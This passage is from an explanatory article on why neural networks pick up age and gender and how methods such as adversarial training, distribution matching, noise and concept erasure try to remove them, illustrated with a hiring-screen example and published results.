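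The network may never fully learn the harder feature. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) attributes this to cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use. Under this loss, each example pushes the network's output toward the correct answer with a force equal to 1 minus the probability the network already gives that answer. The push is 0.5 at a probability of 0.5, but only 0.02 once an easy feature has raised the probability to 0.98. Only that small push remains for learning any other feature from the example. The paper compares this to a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that follows the arrows gets every position in the book right, so it gains almost nothing by learning chess.

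The paper's gender example uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of about 162,000 training images, or 0.85%, show blond men. A standard network trained to distinguish blond from dark hair classified 94.6% of all test images correctly, but only 40.4% of those in its worst group, blond men. Adding a penalty that discourages extreme outputs raised accuracy for the worst group to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%. Evidently, the standard network had not used enough of the information about men's hair in the photographs. Part of the improvement may have come from tuning the penalty separately for each hair colour.

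The employer's screen is less prone to this problem. Age alone predicts the managers' ratings poorly, so the network can still reduce its errors substantially by learning other features. The risk would be greater at a company where nearly everyone with a good rating was a man.

### How far simplicity bias goes

Later work has qualified the claim that networks ignore complex features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the strongest components of networks trained on the same pictures of digits and vehicles, and found that the networks do represent the vehicle. A network can therefore represent a feature without using it in its decisions, much as a probe can find age in a screening model that never uses it.

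Researchers also measure simplicity in different ways. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define it by how few input directions are enough to reproduce a network's behaviour. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that other work relates it to a feature's size and position in an image. Without an agreed measure, it is hard to predict which feature of a CV a network will learn most easily.

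The training procedure also affects which features a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared stochastic gradient descent, the classic method of adjusting weights, with a newer method called Muon on images of digits that also contained a misleading pixel. Gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint because it mainly learned the digit, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright because it learned both features at once.

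Collecting more data can reduce a network's reliance on shortcuts, but only up to a point. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule's total cost is

L + N × d,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and d is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the rule's predictions are imperfect. Suppose an employer's network could learn any of three rules.

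| Rule | L | d | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cut-off in graduation year | 1,000 | 0.3 | below 20,000 |
| Skills shown in past work | 5,000 | 0.1 | 20,000 to 200,000 |
| Skills, plus subtle signs of age | 25,000 | 0 | above 200,000 |

When trained on more applications, the network first drops the crude shortcut, because the rule based on skills now prevents enough errors to justify its length. With many more applications, the gain in accuracy also justifies learning subtle signs of age, which the network uses to match past ratings even more closely. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits with small watermarks that revealed each image's source, and found that networks switched between rules as the theory predicted. As an employer adds data, its network may therefore stop relying on age at first but start again later.

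### Three ways in which age or gender becomes informative

Simplicity bias helps explain why a network chooses one useful feature over another, but not why age or gender is useful at all once the network has the rest of the record. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, divide the input into features caused by the condition a classifier should detect and features caused by the protected attribute. In a photograph of a skin lesion, these might be the lesion and the colour of the surrounding skin. They call data unbiased if the attribute's features add nothing to the prediction once the condition's features are known, and describe three basic ways data can fail this test.

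Groups can differ in how the condition appears, which Jones and colleagues call presentation. For example, if women with a lung disease tend to see a doctor later than men, their X-rays will show more advanced disease. A faint shadow is then more typical of a sick man than of a sick woman, so a network can interpret it better if it also infers the patient's sex.

Groups can also differ in prevalence, which is how common the condition is. In the employer's case, 50% of younger applicants and 30% of older ones are suitable. Suppose that, in both age groups, a certain kind of CV is twice as common among suitable applicants as among unsuitable ones. A younger applicant with this CV has odds of being suitable of 1 × 2, or a probability of 67%. An older applicant with the same CV has odds of 3/7 × 2, or a probability of 46%. With a threshold of 0.5, a network that infers the applicants' ages passes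 the younger one and rejects the older one.

Finally, people may have labelled the groups by different standards, a problem Jones and colleagues call annotation. If managers gave poor ratings to 100 older people who did the job well, the older group's true base rate is 40%. The older applicant's odds should then be 4/6 × 2, a probability of 57%, so that person should pass and is rejected only because the ratings were biased.

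*Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing* (Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky, 2020) reports a similar double standard in CelebA's age labels. Some men labelled "Young" look older than women labelled not young. A network trained on these labels can match them better by taking gender into account.

Different causes can produce the same pattern in the data. The employer's network can learn from the records that fewer older people have good ratings, but not that unfair ratings cause half of the 20-point difference between the base rates in this example. Jones and colleagues conclude that someone who knows the field has to judge where a difference comes from. Some diseases really are more common in one sex, and a diagnostic network may need that information.

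### How easily networks read age and gender

An attribute can affect a network's predictions only if the network can detect it or something correlated with it. Gender is particularly easy to detect in photographs of faces. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared CelebA's labels in pairs to see which of the two a network learned more easily. Perceived gender was easier to learn than every other attribute they compared except glasses and hats, while "Young" was harder to learn than all but four of the others.

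Given what Nam and colleagues found, gender should become a shortcut in face images more often than age does. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by adding artificial faces that broke the link between a protected attribute and the label. For age, the gap in false negative rates between age groups narrowed by 2.1 points on average for labels harder to learn than "Young" and widened by 0.2 points for easier labels. For gender, the gap narrowed by 3.2 points for harder labels and 0.8 for easier ones.

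They also ran a form of swap test by generating pairs of faces that differed mainly in perceived gender. For labels such as smiling and blond hair, which annotators seemed to apply in the same way to women and men, an ordinary classifier's score changed by 0.09 on average. The change was much larger for some rare combinations. When the altered face was masculine with arched eyebrows, a combination found in 2.3% of training images, the arched-eyebrows score changed by 0.41. Some of this change may come from flaws in the generated faces, because the program that made them was also trained on few such faces.

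Networks can predict age and sex from medical images in which a person would hardly look for them. In 2018 researchers at Google trained a network that could tell men from women from photographs of the retina with an AUC of 0.97, and estimate age to within about three years on average. How well a network can predict these attributes depends on the dataset. Jones and colleagues ranked 11 combinations of a medical dataset and an attribute by how well a separate network could predict the attribute from the image. The combinations included age and sex in chest X-rays and retinal photographs, and the results varied widely.

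The ranking of attributes in faces may not hold for job applications. "Young" is a vague label for a photograph, but an application may include a graduation year, which a network can use directly. Gender may be harder to find in a CV without a name or pronouns, though women's colleges, sports teams and periods of parental leave can still reveal it.

A language model also learns associations from its training text, before it is given any employer's records. Guilbeault and colleagues, whose test of ChatGPT's résumé scores showed a preference for older men, first examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb and other platforms. Women appeared younger than men across occupations and social roles, although US census data show no systematic age difference between the sexes in the workforce. Walsh, writing for the University of California, reports that the study found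 the same association in nine language models.

In the résumé experiment, ChatGPT wrote about 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations using male and female names, as Nature Asia reports. According to Stanford University (2025), the model started from the same information for women and men, so the names alone accounted for the lower ages and shorter experience it gave women. A screen built on such a model could likewise infer a lower age and less experience for a real applicant whose CV leaves her age unclear, even if the employer's own records were fair.

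### Protecting one attribute at a time

Features carry information about several attributes at once, so reducing a network's use of one attribute can increase its use of another. Raff and Sylvester (2018), in *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, found this in networks trained on medical records of people with diabetes. Their training method was designed to remove information about a protected attribute from the network's internal values, and they measured the gap between groups as the difference in average predictions.

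| Attribute protected | Gap by race | Gap by gender | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 points | 4.6 points | 62.9% |
| Race | 0.2 points | 7.1 points | 58.4% |
| Gender | 7.9 points | 0.5 points | 59.4% |
| Race and gender | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | 59.8% |

Protecting race nearly eliminated the racial gap but increased the gender gap by more than half. Protecting gender nearly doubled the racial gap. Raff and Sylvester attribute these increases to the network making up for lost information by using other features, which may reveal a different attribute.

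Protecting one attribute doesn't always widen the gap by another. In a second version of the experiment, the network first learned to compress the records and a simple classifier then made the predictions. Protecting gender raised the gap by race from 4.1 to 9.8 points, but protecting race reduced the gap by gender from 2.8 to 2.0 points. Raff and Sylvester give no margins of error for these figures, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

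Training a hiring screen to ignore age could disadvantage women. Years out of work help to reveal age when combined with years of experience, but they also carry information about gender, because women take more career breaks to raise children. A network that can no longer add the two columns might put more weight on career breaks alone. The gap between age groups would then shrink, but women's scores would fall. An employer that trains its screen to ignore age therefore needs to compare the results for women and men within each age group, before and after the change.

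## Training a network to ignore age or gender

Other columns in the data reveal age and gender, so developers who want a network to ignore these attributes have to change its training or edit it afterwards. Some methods only try to make the decisions fairer. Others try to remove the attribute from Z, the internal numbers on which the network bases its decisions, so that nobody who reuses Z can recover it.

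### Rebalancing the data and penalising gaps

The simplest approach is to collect more examples of rare combinations or give the existing ones more weight. A common weight for a person in group a with outcome y is

P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

In the employer's records, 15% of applicants are older and suitable. If age and suitability were unrelated, the share would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, so each of these applicants gets a weight of 20/15, or 1.33. Suitable younger applicants get a weight of 0.8, unsuitable younger ones 1.2 and unsuitable older ones 0.86. After weighting, 40% of each age group is suitable, so a network gains nothing by scoring all older people lower. It may still represent age, for instance because career length helps it interpret other features.

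Another approach leaves the data alone and adds a penalty to the loss. To bring selection rates closer together, training can minimise

L + α × |s₁ − s₂|,

where L is the ordinary prediction loss, s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' average scores, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training compares average scores because a selection rate only changes when someone crosses the threshold, so it usually gives no hint of how to adjust the weights. Other penalties compare the groups' average losses or error rates. All of them act on the network's output, and Z can still contain age.

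### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training works on Z itself. In a hiring screen it would involve three networks. An encoder computes Z from the application, a predictor estimates the manager's rating from Z, and an adversary estimates the applicant's age group from Z. The adversary trains to reduce its own loss, while the encoder and the predictor train to minimise

rating loss − λ × adversary's loss.

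The number λ sets how much hiding age counts relative to predicting ratings.

Training computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight affects the loss, and then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. With gradient reversal, the adversary's gradient updates the adversary as usual, but the program multiplies it by −λ before passing it back to the encoder. The encoder's weights therefore move in the direction that makes age harder to predict.

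An adversary that is always wrong about two groups is as revealing as one that is always right, since swapping its answers gives perfect guesses. Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, avoided this problem by training the encoder until the adversary gives every group the same probability. With K groups, and pₖ as the adversary's probability for group k, their confusion loss is

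−(1/K) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ),

which is lowest when every probability is 1/K.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, start from mutual information, which measures how much Z reveals about the attribute:

I(Z; A) = H(A) − H(A | Z).

H(A) is the uncertainty about someone's group, in bits, and H(A | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. With two equal age groups, H(A) is 1 bit. Knowing an applicant's date of birth would remove all of it, while knowing the employer's pass or reject decision removes only about 0.01 bits. Calculating H(A | Z) exactly requires the true probability of each group given Z, which nobody has, so Kim and colleagues use the adversary's estimates instead and add gradient reversal. If the adversary is weak, Z will seem to contain less information about the attribute than it does.

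### Matching the groups' distributions

Some methods replace the adversary with a measured distance between the groups. One such distance, the maximum mean discrepancy, depends on how similar pairs of people are:

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²).

This similarity is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for very different ones. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within the first group, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between the two groups. It is zero when Z has the same distribution in both groups. Training adds it to the loss as a penalty.

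A developer can train the network to match the distribution of Z between all older and all younger applicants, or only between those with the same recorded outcome. If the first approach fully succeeds, Z has the same distribution in every group, which is called marginal invariance. If the second fully succeeds, Z has the same distribution among suitable applicants of every age, and likewise among unsuitable applicants, which is called class-conditional invariance.

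### Faces in which age and gender went together

Alvi and colleagues tested adversarial training on photographs of actors from the film website IMDb. One training set contained only women up to 30 and men over 40, and another contained only women over 40 and men up to 30. A network learning gender from the first set could do well on that set by treating young faces as female. The test set had equal numbers of women and men at each age.

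Ordinary networks recognised gender in 70% of test faces after training on the first set and 62% after training on the second. With the confusion loss for age, accuracy rose to 86% and 82%.

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different network and a larger set of IMDb faces. They also tested each network on the reversed set, where a network that judged gender by age alone would be wrong every time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

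| Training faces | Method | Gender, reversed set | Gender, test set | Age, reversed set | Age, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women, older men | Ordinary | 59.9 | 84.4 | 54.3 | 77.2 |
| | Alvi and colleagues | 63.7 | 85.6 | 66.8 | 75.1 |
| | Kim and colleagues | 68.0 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 77.4 |
| Older women, young men | Ordinary | 57.8 | 69.8 | 48.9 | 62.0 |
| | Alvi and colleagues | 57.3 | 69.9 | 64.2 | 62.4 |
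| | Kim and colleagues | 64.2 | 74.5 | 62.2 | 63.0 |

The earlier method's gains on gender, 16 and 20 points in the original experiment, shrank to 1.2 and 0.1 points on the new test set. This may be partly because Alvi and colleagues started with a network trained on faces, while Kim and colleagues started with one trained on general photographs. The test sets also differed. In the second experiment, roughly two thirds of the test faces were young women or older men, as in the film industry, so the shortcut often gave the right answer. The reversed set is therefore the better test, and on it even the new method misclassified the gender of about a third of faces.

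Kim and colleagues had much larger gains when they removed colour from networks that recognise digits. They suggest that faces are harder because age and gender are not independent, so removing one also removes evidence about the other.

Later methods did better on the same faces. For networks learning age from older women and young men, *EnD* (2021) reports that accuracy on the reversed set rose from 48.9% to 74.3%. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) reports 76.0% for the same method with the training sets swapped.

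Such scores show how much a network's answers depend on the unwanted attribute. To test what information remained in the representation Z, Alvi and colleagues trained probes on networks that had learned to disregard several attributes at once. The probes recovered gender from an ordinary age classifier 99% of the time and from one trained to disregard gender 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Their accuracy in recovering age from a gender classifier fell from 70% to 12% after the same kind of training, where guessing gives 8%.

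Those results suggest that most of the information had gone, but how much remains can depend on which photographs are tested. *SensitiveNets* (Morales, Fierrez and colleagues, 2019) used an adversarial method to remove gender and ethnicity from a face recognition network. On faces from the training collection, three kinds of probe identified gender correctly 55% to 59% of the time, compared with 95% to 98% before the removal. On another collection, the same kinds of probe were correct 65% to 67% of the time.

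Morales and colleagues also retested *Learning Not to Learn* on an attractiveness classifier, using training data in which 70% of the attractive faces were female. The ordinary classifier recognised 92.6% of attractive women and 62.6% of attractive men. *Learning Not to Learn* changed these rates to 81.1% and 68.3%. *SensitiveNets* changed them to 81.4% and 87.5%, which reversed the gap.

### Networks that are fair only on their training data

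Penalties on group gaps work reasonably well for small models. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tried these penalties on a large network that detects five conditions in chest X-rays. They measured the difference in AUC between women and men, averaged over the conditions.

| Penalty | Training gap | Validation gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
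| None | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Unequal losses | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Violations of equalized odds | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Unequal selection rates | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

With two of the penalties, performance was almost equal in training, but the gap on the test set was larger than with no penalty. The test set has only 234 X-rays, so chance may explain much of the increase. On the validation set, which has about 45,000 X-rays that these networks did not train on, the penalties hardly changed the gap. It is therefore safer to conclude that they had little effect than that they widened the gap. The penalty on unequal losses reduced the test gap between women and men, but it widened gaps between age groups in detecting one of the conditions.

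A penalty on unequal error rates can fail because a large network can memorise its training examples. Suppose an employer trains a network to screen job applicants, and it reproduces every rating in the training records. Its true positive rate is then 100% for both age groups and its false positive rate is 0%, so it satisfies equalized odds on those records whatever rule it has learned. The penalty is zero, so it does not change the network. The network will make mistakes on new applicants, and nothing in training has constrained how those mistakes are divided between younger and older people.

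A penalty on unequal selection rates remains even if the network memorises the training records perfectly, because it then reproduces their base rates of 50% for younger people and 30% for older people. But the network can avoid the penalty by memorising exceptions. It might learn to reject 100 particular younger people and pass 100 particular older ones, which equalises the rates in the records without changing how it treats anyone else.

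Cherepanova and colleagues saw a similar failure in face recognition. Their network recognised women less accurately than men, so they trained it to separate women's faces more widely from one another. The accuracy gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points on new photographs of people in the training set, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on photographs of other people. Applying penalties to a separate set of examples didn't solve the problem, apparently because the network overfitted that set.

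Deliberately mislabelling 30% of the men's training photographs worked better for faces. Accuracy on women's faces rose by 0.8 points, and the gap between men and women shrank from 4.6 to 3 points. The same method gave erratic results on X-rays.

They also retested the approach of *SensitiveNets*. With a strong enough penalty, the adversary could do no better than give the same answer for every face. When the penalty acted on men's photographs, the accuracy gap between men and women shrank from 4.6 to 1.8 points, but accuracy fell for both, from 94.1% to 87.7% for men and from 89.5% to 85.9% for women. When it acted on women's photographs, the gap grew to 8.4 points.

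### A theorem about what networks keep

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, argue that many of these networks cannot remove the attribute at all. Each layer of a network computes

Zᵢ = σ(Wᵢ Zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ),

where Wᵢ and bᵢ are weights and σ is the activation, a simple function applied to each number separately. Their theorem states that if the network is deterministic and σ is one-to-one, then I(Zᵢ; A) = I(X; A) at every layer. Z would then contain exactly as much information about age as the application.

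The proof treats the network as a way of relabelling applicants. If different applications always produce different values of Z, then Z has the same entropy as X, both overall and within each age group. Since

I(X; A) = H(X) − H(X | A),

and neither term on the right changes when Z replaces X, the information about age doesn't change either. The theorem covers activations such as the sigmoid and tanh, which squeeze any number into a fixed range without giving two inputs the same output.

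The theorem assumes numbers of unlimited precision. A computer rounds a sigmoid value very close to 1 to exactly 1, which can merge different applicants, and a network that stores only a few bits per number merges many more. The theorem also does not cover ReLU, a common activation that merges inputs by replacing negative values with zero, or networks that add random noise, because Z is then no longer a fixed function of the application. In these cases removal is possible, but training may still fail to achieve it. For example, when features take a limited number of values, the information in a ReLU network changes in jumps, so training gets no gradient to follow.

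There is a gap in the proof when a layer has fewer numbers than the one before it. Cerrato and colleagues say that the mapping remains one-to-one in that case, but a one-to-one activation doesn't guarantee this. Take applicants A and B from the earlier example, who are 35 and 42. Both have 11 years of experience, but A has been out of work for 2 years and B for 9. A layer that computes only

tanh(0.1 × experience)

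gives both of them tanh(1.1), so it has discarded the difference between them.

The theorem is still a useful warning, because such exact cancellation is rare. If training leaves a weight of 0.001 on years out of work, the outputs still differ, at about 0.801 for A and 0.804 for B. For any finite list of applicants, almost every choice of weights gives different applications different outputs, even in a narrow layer. But when features vary continuously, a layer narrower than its input has to merge some inputs, and it can lose information about age even with ordinary weights.

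The example also shows how information can be present but hard to extract. A probe trained on few examples might fail to detect a difference of 0.003, especially if other features cause much larger ones, so the theorem doesn't predict how accurately anyone can recover age from Z in practice.

### A large search for the missing attribute

Cerrato and colleagues tested this with eight methods on six datasets, which covered reoffending, income, credit risk and bank marketing, with race, gender or age as the protected attribute. For each combination, they randomly split the data into training and test sets 15 times, tried 100 settings of the method, and retrained the method with the best setting using 11 different weights on fairness. They trained about 225,000 models in all.

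They then gave the outputs of each network's second-to-last layer to an automated machine learning program, which searches many kinds of model for the best predictor. The program trained about 110,000 models to predict the protected attribute from these outputs. Earlier studies had usually tried only a few such models and did not always report how they had tuned them.

Most methods offered similar compromises between accuracy and equal selection rates, but they differed in how much information about the attribute they left in Z. Four methods used noise or low-precision numbers, and with a high enough weight on fairness, the program could predict the attribute from their representations little better than by guessing. One of the four was deterministic and relied on low precision alone, so noise was not essential for hiding the attribute.

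The other four methods, including gradient reversal and one based on the maximum mean discrepancy, were deterministic and used ordinary numbers. The program recovered the attribute from them well above chance at many or all of the fairness weights. Replacing tanh with ReLU in the gradient-reversal network didn't reliably help, even though the theorem allows the attribute to be removed in that case.

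On the COMPAS data, gradient reversal produced fairly equal selection rates, but race could still be recovered from the representation Z. Cerrato and colleagues point out that when the attribute and the outcome are correlated, a poor classifier can look fair because it makes little use of either. Equal selection rates are therefore no evidence that training has removed the attribute. The distinction between equal rates and removal matters most if a trusted organisation is supposed to remove the attribute before sharing Z with companies that will build their own classifiers on it.

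These findings cast doubt on earlier reports of complete success. *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) described its network as completely invariant to age on the Adult census data because a probe identified people's age group 67% of the time, which was the larger group's share of the data. It made the same argument for gender on German credit data, where the figure was 80%.

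Even when Z contains information about the protected attribute, a probe may be no more accurate than always guessing the larger group. Suppose Z divides people into two halves, and the smaller age group makes up 20% of one half and 46% of the other. The larger group is the best guess in both halves, so accuracy stays at 67%, although members of the smaller group are more than twice as common in one half as in the other. The AUC would be about 0.65, compared with 0.5 if Z were uninformative. Cerrato and colleagues reported both accuracy and AUC.

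### Adding noise

Noise can destroy information about a protected attribute, but how much remains depends on what else the network passes on. In *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2022), each neuron in one layer outputs 1 with a probability that the network computes, and 0 otherwise. This makes it possible to calculate how much each neuron reveals about the attribute, and training penalises the sum. On the COMPAS data, this network's decisions became steadily fairer as the weight on fairness increased (a correlation of 0.92), while adversarial training responded unpredictably.

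The sum can be smaller than the information in the whole layer, although the paper states that it never is. For example, two neurons might agree for every younger applicant and disagree for every older one, while each outputs 1 half the time in both groups. Neither neuron alone reveals anything about age, so the sum is zero, but the pair reveals the age group exactly. A second version of the method avoids this problem by counting how often each pattern of outputs occurs.

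Tang, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *FairNVT*, add noise only where they expect to find the protected attribute. They attach two small branches to a pretrained image network. The task branch learns, for example, whether a person is smiling, and the sensitive branch learns the person's gender. The method limits the size of the sensitive branch's output, adds random noise to it and joins it to the task branch's output to form Z. Training minimises

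task loss + β₁ × gender loss + β₂ × overlap + β₃ × gap in average scores,

where the overlap term measures how similar the branches are and how strongly the task branch depends on gender.

For smiling, the gap in positive predictions between women and men fell from 16.4 to 9.1 points, while accuracy rose from 89.6% to 93.1%. For a classifier of large noses, the gap between age groups fell from 30.8 to 22.9 points. The penalty on average scores alone had already reduced that gap to 22.2 points, so adding the branches and noise did not narrow it further, but it did raise accuracy from 80.7% to 83.4%.

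Tang and colleagues also trained probes on each part of the network. The table gives the average of each probe's accuracy in the two groups, which would be 50% if the probe were guessing.

| Input to the probe | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive branch before noise | 99.0% | 80.1% |
| Task branch alone | 68.6% | 60.4% |
| Z with one draw of noise | 51.7% | 53.2% |
| Z with 5 draws averaged | 62.0% | 59.7% |
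| Z with 50 draws averaged | 92.3% | 76.3% |

Z contains the task branch's output unchanged, so a probe that ignored the noisy part could recover gender at least 68.6% of the time, even though the third row suggests near-perfect removal. Larger probes with up to ten hidden layers did not learn to do this, which shows that even a fairly powerful probe can be misleading.

The last row describes someone who can run the network repeatedly on the same photograph. Averaging 50 draws cuts the variance of the noise to one fiftieth and reveals most of what the noise hid. A company could prevent this by storing one noisy result per person and keeping the network private, but the task branch would still contain the information.

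### Deleting directions from a trained network

Concept erasure edits Z after training, so it is much cheaper than training a network again. Null-space projection is one form. If u is a direction that predicts the attribute, of length 1, and m is the average representation, the edit is

z′ = z − (u · (z − m)) u.

Everyone then has the same value along u, and everything at right angles to it stays the same.

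Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average Z. Their method makes the averages equal in one step, instead of repeatedly searching for directions, and changes the representation as little as possible.

The guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose one of the numbers in Z is always 0 for younger applicants and is either −1 or 1, equally often, for older ones. The average is 0 in both groups, so a linear probe learns nothing from it, but squaring the number reveals everyone's age group. The later layers of a network are also nonlinear, so they could use the age information that such an edit leaves behind. Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) extended erasure to nonlinear patterns. They could protect gender against a chosen family of nonlinear probes, but found no single version that worked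 against all nonlinear probes.

Even partial erasure can greatly change a model's decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models on hiring tasks. Instructions to avoid bias had seemed sufficient in simple tests, but failed when the researchers added realistic details such as a company's culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed between races or genders by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

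Karvonen and Marks used a simple artificial dataset to find directions for race and gender in each model's activations. They then set the activations to a neutral value along those directions while the model assessed candidates. This reduced the differences to below 1% in most tests and below 2.5% in all of them, with little loss of general ability. The edit also worked when the model could infer a candidate's race from their college rather than their name.

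For a hiring tool, this is stronger evidence than a failed probe, because it measures the decisions in settings that differ from the data used to find the directions. It doesn't show that the activations no longer contain information about race or gender, and the study did not test age. A direction for age would be harder to isolate, because older applicants usually have more experience on their CVs.

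## What invariance costs when the attribute and the outcome are correlated

If the employer manages to remove all information about age from Z, the screen will pass both age groups at the same rate. Their base rates are 50% and 30%, so the screen's decisions must differ from the records for some people.

### A floor under the error rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, worked out the least possible disagreement. For one group, let p be the base rate, s the selection rate and e the share of people the screen gets wrong. Every false positive adds one person to those who pass, and every false negative takes one away. The selection rate can therefore differ from the base rate by at most the error rate, or |s − p| ≤ e. If both groups have the same selection rate s, then

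|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − s| + |s − p₁| ≤ e₀ + e₁.

In the running example, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 points, so at least one of them is 10% or more. This holds even for an employer that knows exactly who would do the job well. If it passes 40% of each group, it rejects 100 suitable younger people and passes 100 unsuitable older ones. If it passes 50% of each group, it makes no mistakes about younger people but passes 200 unsuitable older ones.

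Overall accuracy can hide these mistakes when one group is small. With 1,900 younger applicants and 100 older ones, the all-knowing employer could pass half of each group and be wrong about only 1% of applicants, but those 20 people would be a fifth of the older group. In principle, requiring equal error rates instead of equal selection rates doesn't force the employer to make mistakes. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect classifier meets that requirement even when base rates differ.

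The employer can't work out from the floor how many mistakes parity will add in practice. Its screen misclassifies 20% of each group, so the two error rates already add up to 40 percentage points. Equalising selection rates by passing another 120 older applicants, 24 of them suitable, would raise total mistakes from 400 to 472. Rejecting 120 younger applicants who score 0.8 instead would also add 72.

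If the employer tolerates a gap between selection rates, the floor drops by the size of that gap. A 5-point gap lowers it from 20 points to 15.

Zhao and Gordon tested this on the Adult census data, using adversarial training to hide gender. In that data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned more than $50,000, so the floor is 19.7 percentage points.

| Weight on hiding gender | Selection gap | Overall error | Men's and women's error rates added together |
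|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 15.7% | 27.5 points |
| 0.1 | 19.0 points | 15.9% | 27.8 points |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 16.2% | 28.6 points |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 16.6% | 29.5 points |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 20.1% | 36.0 points |

Raising the weight from 0 to 5 closed most of the gap, removing 15.7 points, and added less than 1 point to the overall error. Raising it from 5 to 50 removed another 0.4 points of the gap and added 3.5 points to the error. A developer who stops at a moderate weight may therefore get nearly all of the benefit.

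Zhao and Gordon also proved that invariance brings the groups' error rates closer together if the same decision rule is best for both groups and outcomes are highly predictable. Neither condition seems to hold for the census data. The difference between men's and women's error rates was 11.5 points without adversarial training and 11.2 points with the largest weight.

### How much information can remain

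Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, put a limit on what Z can reveal about the outcome:

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; A) + H(Y | A).

The left-hand side is the information Z contains about the outcome, which limits how well any classifier built on Z can perform. I(Z; A) is the information about the attribute that remains in Z, and it is zero if removal has succeeded. H(Y | A) is the uncertainty about the outcome given only the person's group.

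A proof takes two lines:

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; Y, A) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; Y | A),

I(Z; Y | A) ≤ H(Y | A).

Z contains at least as much information about the outcome and the group together as about the outcome alone. This total is the information Z contains about the group, plus what Z adds about the outcome once the group is known. The second part can't exceed the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when only the group is known.

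Li and colleagues measure information in nats, which use natural logarithms, so 1 bit is 0.693 nats. In the running example, the uncertainty is 0.693 nats for a younger applicant, whose chance of being suitable is 50%, and 0.611 nats for an older one, whose chance is 30%. H(Y | A) is the average, 0.652 nats. A perfect screen would need 0.673 nats, so the bound rules out only the last 3% of that information. The employer's present decisions contain about 0.19 nats of information about suitability, far below the limit. The floor on error rates constrains this employer more than the bound does.

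The information bound matters when the group nearly determines the outcome. Suppose 98% of a company's younger workers have good ratings but only 2% of its older ones do. H(Y | A) is then 0.098 nats, and a perfect screen would need 0.693, so a network with no information about age could retain at most 14% of the information needed. The bound is looser for blond hair given sex in the CelebA photographs, where H(Y | A) is 0.36 nats and a perfect classifier would need about 0.42. If the attribute fixes the label completely, H(Y | A) is zero, and a classifier with no information about the attribute can do no better than guessing.

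### Six methods under extreme correlation

Li and colleagues created that last case by keeping only the 89,754 CelebA training photographs that show blond women or non-blond men. They trained an ordinary network and six removal methods, including *Learning Not to Learn* and *EnD*, to recognise blond hair. They tested all seven on 720 photographs with equal numbers of blond and non-blond women and men.

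The ordinary network was 66.1% accurate, and the six methods were between 63.2% and 66.8% accurate. In the ordinary network, Z contained all the information about sex, an estimated 0.57 nats, and the methods removed at most 3.5% of it. In a similar experiment with the Adult data, they removed none, and every network's accuracy was between 50% and 51%.

The information estimates alone don't show that these networks relied on sex. Hair colour reveals sex perfectly in the training photographs, so a network that used only hair colour would also seem to contain full information about sex. The test photographs of blond men and of women who are not blond provide better evidence. The ordinary network classified 34% of them correctly, and none of the six methods did noticeably better, although guessing would give 50%.

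Li and colleagues built 16 training sets between the extreme one and the original by returning exceptions to the data. Each method performed about as well as the ordinary network until the correlation had weakened to a certain point, and then began to outperform it. The pattern was the same with coloured digits, where earlier studies had reported results only for the range of correlations where the methods work.

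Small datasets are the most likely to contain such extremes. An employer with 40 past hires may have no well-rated worker over 55. The correlation is much weaker in one of the paper's own examples involving age, a study that used brain scans to diagnose HIV. Patients were 51 years old on average and the comparison group 45. Li and colleagues call age a very strong bias there, but the standard deviations were 8 and 17 years, so knowing a person's age would still leave most of the uncertainty about the diagnosis.

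### Why removal depends on where the network is used

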